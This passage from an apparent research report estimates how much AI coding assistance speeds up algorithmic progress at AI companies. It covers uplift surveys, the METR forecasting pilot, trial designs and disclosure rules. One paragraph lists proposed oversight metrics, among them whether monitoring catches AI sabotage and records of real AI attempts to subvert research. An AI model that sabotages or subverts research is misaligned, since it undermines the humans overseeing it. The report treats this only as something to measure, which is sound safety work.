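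Later evidence is more favourable to the scenario. METR's November review of Anthropic implied a multiplier of about 2 by the rough calculation given earlier, with a range from 1.4 to 2.7. The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 is 1.9. If the central estimate is right, *AI 2027* was too optimistic about early 2026 but nearly right for Anthropic by the end of the year.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

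In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons, if only the data existed. By August, the team had made it the preferred method. The simple version assumes that the excess of coding uplift over 1 grows exponentially:

U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

U₀ is coding uplift today, d is the doubling time of the uplift's excess over 1x, and t is the time from now. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x for today's uplift and five months for the doubling time. These give an uplift of 6.3x after a year and 20x after about 21 months, or in May 2028 counting from August 2026. He chose 20x as the uplift at which a company would have an automated coder.

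Coding uplift still has to become faster progress. The next table assumes that coding is half of the work, that AI helps with nothing else, and that Greenblatt's rule holds with experiment compute fixed:

| Months from August 2026 | Coding uplift | Progress multiplier, Amdahl | Progress multiplier, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x | 1.17x | 1.21x |
| 6 | 3.3x | 1.27x | 1.39x |
| 12 | 6.3x | 1.35x | 1.66x |
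| 21 | 20x | 1.43x | 2.28x |

The multiplier passes 1.5 after about nine months, in May 2027, under Cobb-Douglas, but never under Amdahl's law, because even instant coding would make algorithms improve only 1.46 times as fast. The starting values may be too low, however, since they are below the 1.34x implied by Greenblatt's private estimate. If the estimate is right, either coding uplift was already above 2x in August or AI was helping with more than code.

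### How good the inputs are

The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Assumption | Coding uplift after a year | Time to reach 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 6.3x | 21 months |
| Uplift is 1.2x today | 2.1x | 33 months |
| Uplift is 4x today | 16.8x | 13 months |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 11.8x | 15 months |
| Excess doubles every 7 months | 4.3x | 30 months |

Kokotajlo based the 2x estimate on several sources, including METR's second trial, but the doubling time depends mostly on Anthropic's staff surveys. Staff reported 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The excess over 1x therefore grew from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened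 this to five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

The two surveys are hard to compare. The 1.25x is the median among 30 people chosen because they used Claude Code most, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey.

The AI Futures Project accepts that staff probably exaggerate, but argues that the trend holds unless the exaggeration has grown a lot. This is true if staff always overstate their gain above 1x by the same factor, for example by reporting twice the true gain, but not if they overstate their total speed by a constant factor. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey answers by 1.5 gives 0.83x and 2.7x, so the gain starts below zero and has no doubling time.

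The exaggeration from task substitution has probably grown too. In the earlier example of the engineer who writes documents and code, a reported gain of 1.25x corresponds to a value gain of 1.22x, and a reported gain of 4x corresponds to a value gain of 2.65x. Replacing the survey answers with these values lengthens the corrected doubling time from 3.5 months to about 4.4 months. Kokotajlo's figure of five months allows for that much exaggeration, but not much more.

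METR's survey of technical workers suggests slower growth. The value gain they reported rose from 1.3x to 2x in a year, which implies that the excess over 1x doubled about every seven months. Anthropic's later polls suggest faster growth. If the 12x reported in October was an average, the excess had doubled about every three months since April. All of these figures are self-reports, so they only weakly support any particular doubling time. A sensible range is probably at least as wide as the one in the table.

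The level of uplift that would mark an automated coder is also uncertain. It is 32x rather than 20x in the team's full model, which adds three or four months to the forecast. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that programmers' gains might stop growing while other staff kept benefiting, or that managers might give work to AI instead of employees long before uplift reached 32x.

Extrapolations of coding uplift, time horizons and revenue gave similar dates for an automated coder, which encouraged Kokotajlo. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because in the team's model all three depend on the same forecast of how quickly AI capabilities grow, and an error in that forecast would shift the dates together. The forecasters also chose many of the inputs by judgement. They tried not to look at the results first, but admit that they may have been biased towards their existing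 views. Lifland saw results from the simple model before choosing his uplift inputs.

All the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments slow that development, a missed date would not necessarily mean the method was wrong.

### METR's forecasting pilot

Forecasters outside the team expected less. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups about the threefold acceleration described at the start: eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records on general forecasting questions. The experts' median probability that it would happen before 2029 was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that post-training was the part of AI development most likely to speed up sharply, and that the growth of physical compute was unlikely to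 accelerate much.

A threefold acceleration in overall progress requires a progress multiplier much higher than 1.5. If algorithms supply half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve five times as fast to triple the overall pace. *AI 2027* gives its superhuman coder a multiplier of five in March 2027. The forecasters in the pilot could therefore reject that part of the scenario and still expect a multiplier of 1.5.

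METR also asked how the answers would change if AI reached certain milestones. When asked to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median from 8% to 18%, while the experts barely changed theirs, from 20% to 20.5%. Beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would have changed neither group's answers much, since many of them already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

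With 18 participants, one person can shift these medians noticeably. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and the written explanations suggest that some participants understood the questions differently. The answers about month-long projects are still useful because they describe an ability that researchers can test. Agents fell short of it in the NeurIPS experiment, even on six-day projects.

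## Measurements that would settle the question

Forecasters disagree about the speed-up largely because nobody has properly measured the steps by which better coding assistants lead to better algorithms. The table lists a measurement for each step and the results that would count for or against a progress multiplier of 1.5.

| Step | Measurement | Favours 1.5 or more | Counts against | Who could do it |
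|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up coding | Fixed tasks with a new or an old model | About 4x or more | Under 1.5x | Laboratories, METR |
| Faster coding yields more research | Managers' estimates of value gain | 2.1x or more | Under 1.5x | Laboratories |
| More research yields better algorithms | Random changes in staff and compute | Twice the staff brings 1.36x the progress or more | Under 1.2x | Laboratories |
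| Algorithms improve faster because of AI | Old and new training recipes compared | AI adds a third of the gain (in logs) | Under a sixth | Laboratories, with outside auditors |
| Better algorithms yield better assistants | The first trial, repeated at each release | Each ECI point adds 2.7% or more to research effort | Close to 0% | Laboratories |

The first two rows assume that coding is half the work, that AI helps with nothing else, and that Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 is right. The third assumes a researcher uplift of 2.5x, Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic. The last row is about whether research effort can rise by half again in the following year.

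### Newer models against older ones

A laboratory could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, without changing any team's staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask for such a randomised trial because existing studies estimate the total effect of AI, not what a slightly better model adds. The trial would also avoid the problem METR (2026) had when developers refused to work without AI.

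The ideal older model would date from late 2024, because Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparison with a laboratory that has no later AI. But staff might resist using a model that old almost as much as having none. The laboratory could instead compare each model with the one before it and multiply the gains. Three gains of 1.15x, for example, multiply to 1.52x. The errors would also accumulate. If each step has a margin of 10%, the total could be anywhere from about 1.3x to 1.8x.

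The main drawback is slower research. If the true multiplier is 1.5 and half of the teams use a late-2024 model for three months, the laboratory loses about 4% of a year's progress, or roughly two weeks.

The trial's main flaw is that teams share what they find, so a team with the old model can adopt a better training method that another team discovered with the new one. The laboratory should credit each improvement to the team that found it, and count it only if it still works in a larger model. Even then, the trial would not show what happens when every team speeds up at once and they all pursue the same ideas.

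### How large the trial would have to be

Suppose the laboratory scores each team by the algorithmic progress it adds in three months. Let s be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of those scores. At s = 0.6, a team one standard deviation above the middle adds 1.8 times as much as a typical team, and at s = 1 it adds 2.7 times as much. To tell a multiplier of 1.5 from one of 1.2, the number of teams needed in each group is

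n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / (ln 1.5 − ln 1.2)² ≈ 315·s²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The last column of the table assumes that teams' past results predict half of the variance in their scores, which halves the number of teams needed.

| Spread s | Teams per group | Teams in total | Total, using past results |
|---|---|---|---|
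| 0.6 | 114 | 228 | 114 |
| 0.8 | 202 | 404 | 202 |
| 1.0 | 316 | 632 | 316 |
| 1.5 | 710 | 1,420 | 710 |

The confidence interval in METR's first trial implies a spread of about 0.6 for single programming tasks. The spread is probably larger for research, since many teams find nothing useful in three months. With s = 1 and five people per team, the trial would need about 3,160 researchers. That could be most of a leading company's research staff, which Chan and colleagues put in the thousands. A trial meant only to show that AI helps, by distinguishing a speedup of 1.5 from no speedup, would need less than a third as many teams.

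A company could get the same 632 scores from 79 teams by switching each team between models every six weeks for about a year. But teams would be tempted to save suitable work for the weeks with the better model, just as some of METR's developers held back tasks. The scores would also be noisier because each would cover a shorter period.

A trial with fixed tasks would need far fewer people. Under Greenblatt's rule, multipliers of 1.2 and 1.5 correspond to researcher uplifts of 1.4x and 2.1x, which are easier to tell apart. With a spread of 0.6, 35 people per group would be enough. Paying all 70 for eight hours at $150 an hour would cost $84,000, plus computing power. METR or a university could afford that, but the trial would measure only researcher uplift, not the labour exponent.

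### Varying staff and compute

The randomised compute trials that Whitfill and Wu plan could also measure the labour exponent if the laboratory varied the number of staff on each team. If doubling the staff with the same chips produces 1.36 times the progress, a 2.5x uplift in researchers' productivity would be just enough to make research 50 percent faster. If it produces only 1.2 times the progress, researchers would have to be 4.7 times as productive.

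Doubling a laboratory's staff would reveal little about whether compute sets a hard limit, because the result would be almost the same whether the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute was 0.5 or 1. Ten times the staff would produce 2 times the progress at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.5 times at 1, but no laboratory can hire that many people for a trial.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour in these experiments. A laboratory can easily give one team ten times as many agents as another. But agents working alone seem to run out of improvements quickly, so a disappointing result could mean either that chips are scarce or that the agents lack ideas. A trial with human staff would probably give too low an exponent, because adding people isn't quite the same as making existing staff faster: new people may duplicate each other's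 work.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also proposes randomizing compute budgets and testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. A trial that used only 1% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute would have cost $50 million.

### Asking managers

A much cheaper option, also from Cunningham and colleagues, is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with (A) twice the researchers, (B) twice the compute, or (C) twice as much of both. The answer to A gives the labour exponent directly. The three answers together also show how easily labour can replace compute. If C is 2x, multiplying A by B should give 2x when the elasticity is 1 and less when it is lower:

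| Elasticity | A: twice the researchers | B: twice the compute | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.52x | 1.42x | 2.15x |
| 1 | 1.46x | 1.37x | 2.00x |
| 0.5 | 1.38x | 1.29x | 1.78x |
| 0.2 | 1.20x | 1.15x | 1.37x |

The table starts from a labour exponent of 0.55. The survey would take perhaps an hour of each manager's time, and an outside group could run it at several companies. Its main flaw is that managers would be guessing about laboratories they have never run. Small errors matter because an elasticity of 0.5 changes the answer to A by only 0.08. The answers could reveal a very tight compute limit, but they could hardly distinguish between the middle rows of the table.

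Managers may judge value gain better than researchers do. METR recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, rather than researchers about themselves, because they are closer to decisions about whether AI tools are worth the money. The question should be about value gain rather than speed gain. A median value gain of 2.1x or more among people who improve algorithms would favour a multiplier of 1.5, while a median below 1.5x would count against it.

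Value surveys are cheap. METR paid about 70% of its 349 respondents an average of $200 each, or roughly $50,000 in total. The main flaw of these surveys is that people find it hard to imagine their work without AI. METR wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they later report. It also suggests asking people how much money they would accept to lose their AI tools for a month, then taking the tools away from some of them. But even a perfect survey of individuals would leave out research that agents do alone and gains from reorganising the company.

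### Comparing old and new recipes

Laboratories could measure algorithmic progress directly by saving their full training recipe, including the data, every six months. They could then train models with the old and new recipes and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same scores. If algorithms improve 3x a year without AI, the old recipe should need 1.7 times as much compute as one developed six months later. If AI makes that progress 50 percent faster, the old recipe should need 2.3 times as much.

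The laboratory should repeat the comparison at several scales, as Cunningham and colleagues ask, because some methods save more compute in larger models.

A run of 10^22 operations would cost about $17,000, assuming an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. A run of 10^24 would cost $1.7 million, and one the size of GPT-4's about $35 million. A university could afford the small runs but doesn't have the training recipes.

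The comparison measures how fast algorithms improve, but not how fast they would have improved without AI. To estimate that, the laboratory could remove every change that AI found and train the model again. Suppose the new recipe saves 2.3x with those changes and 1.7x without them. AI then contributed about a third of the gain in log terms, which means it made algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast. This estimate would be too high if people would have found some of the same changes themselves, and too low if AI also helped people find the others. Auditors would need to see how the laboratory assigned credit, since many discoveries will be joint work.

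### Fourteen metrics for automated research

Experiments take time, so companies also need figures they can track routinely. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, eight of which bear closely on the speed of research:

| Metric | Feasibility | Commercial or public sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
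| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys of AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How compute is divided among activities | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |

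The other six concern human oversight: tests of whether monitoring catches sabotage, tests for misaligned behaviour, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, defects in AI's work, real attempts by AI to subvert research, and lists of what AI may do without approval.

None of the 14 measurements gives the progress multiplier by itself. Compute's share of spending could rise because AI is replacing researchers or because the company is training a bigger model. A fall in the number of researchers would suggest automation, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so companies might keep hiring. AI could also take over nearly all of the work without speeding it up much if one human task still limits the overall pace.

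Kwa's estimate lacks time records, which Chan and colleagues suggest collecting with software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and employees may object to being watched.

### What companies publish and what rules require

Cunningham and colleagues have a shorter list of requests, and companies have met little of it:

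| Data requested | Public so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute since 2024 | Uncertain outside estimates | Company figures, including post-training |
| Research spending by input | Research compute for a few companies, and total staff numbers | Spending on researchers and on running AI for research |
| AI's share of technical advances | Anthropic's rating of how much work Claude leads | Which improvements AI found, and how much each saved |

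A published breakdown of research spending by input would help most in narrowing the estimate of the labour exponent. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of that spending. If budgets reflect what each input is worth, the labour exponent is between 0.25 and 0.41, and a multiplier of 1.5 requires a labour uplift of 2.7x to 5.1x.

Company safety policies cover automated research, but they mostly set thresholds rather than require regular figures. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress. OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement is an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024. Google DeepMind recommends strong security for models that could greatly accelerate AI development. A company could apply any of these policies without publishing the data needed to estimate a multiplier.

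The law requires little more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but this requirement doesn't cover research speed. Chan and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, and that many leading companies stopped publishing their pre-training compute in 2024.

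The later paper on intelligence explosions by Chan and colleagues concludes that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify which indicators to report. It urges governments to consider requiring standard figures on research spending, AI's share of research contributions and gains in algorithmic efficiency. Companies could protect trade secrets by giving these figures only to governments and auditors. Outside checks would still matter, because a company that fears regulation has a reason to understate how much of its research AI does.
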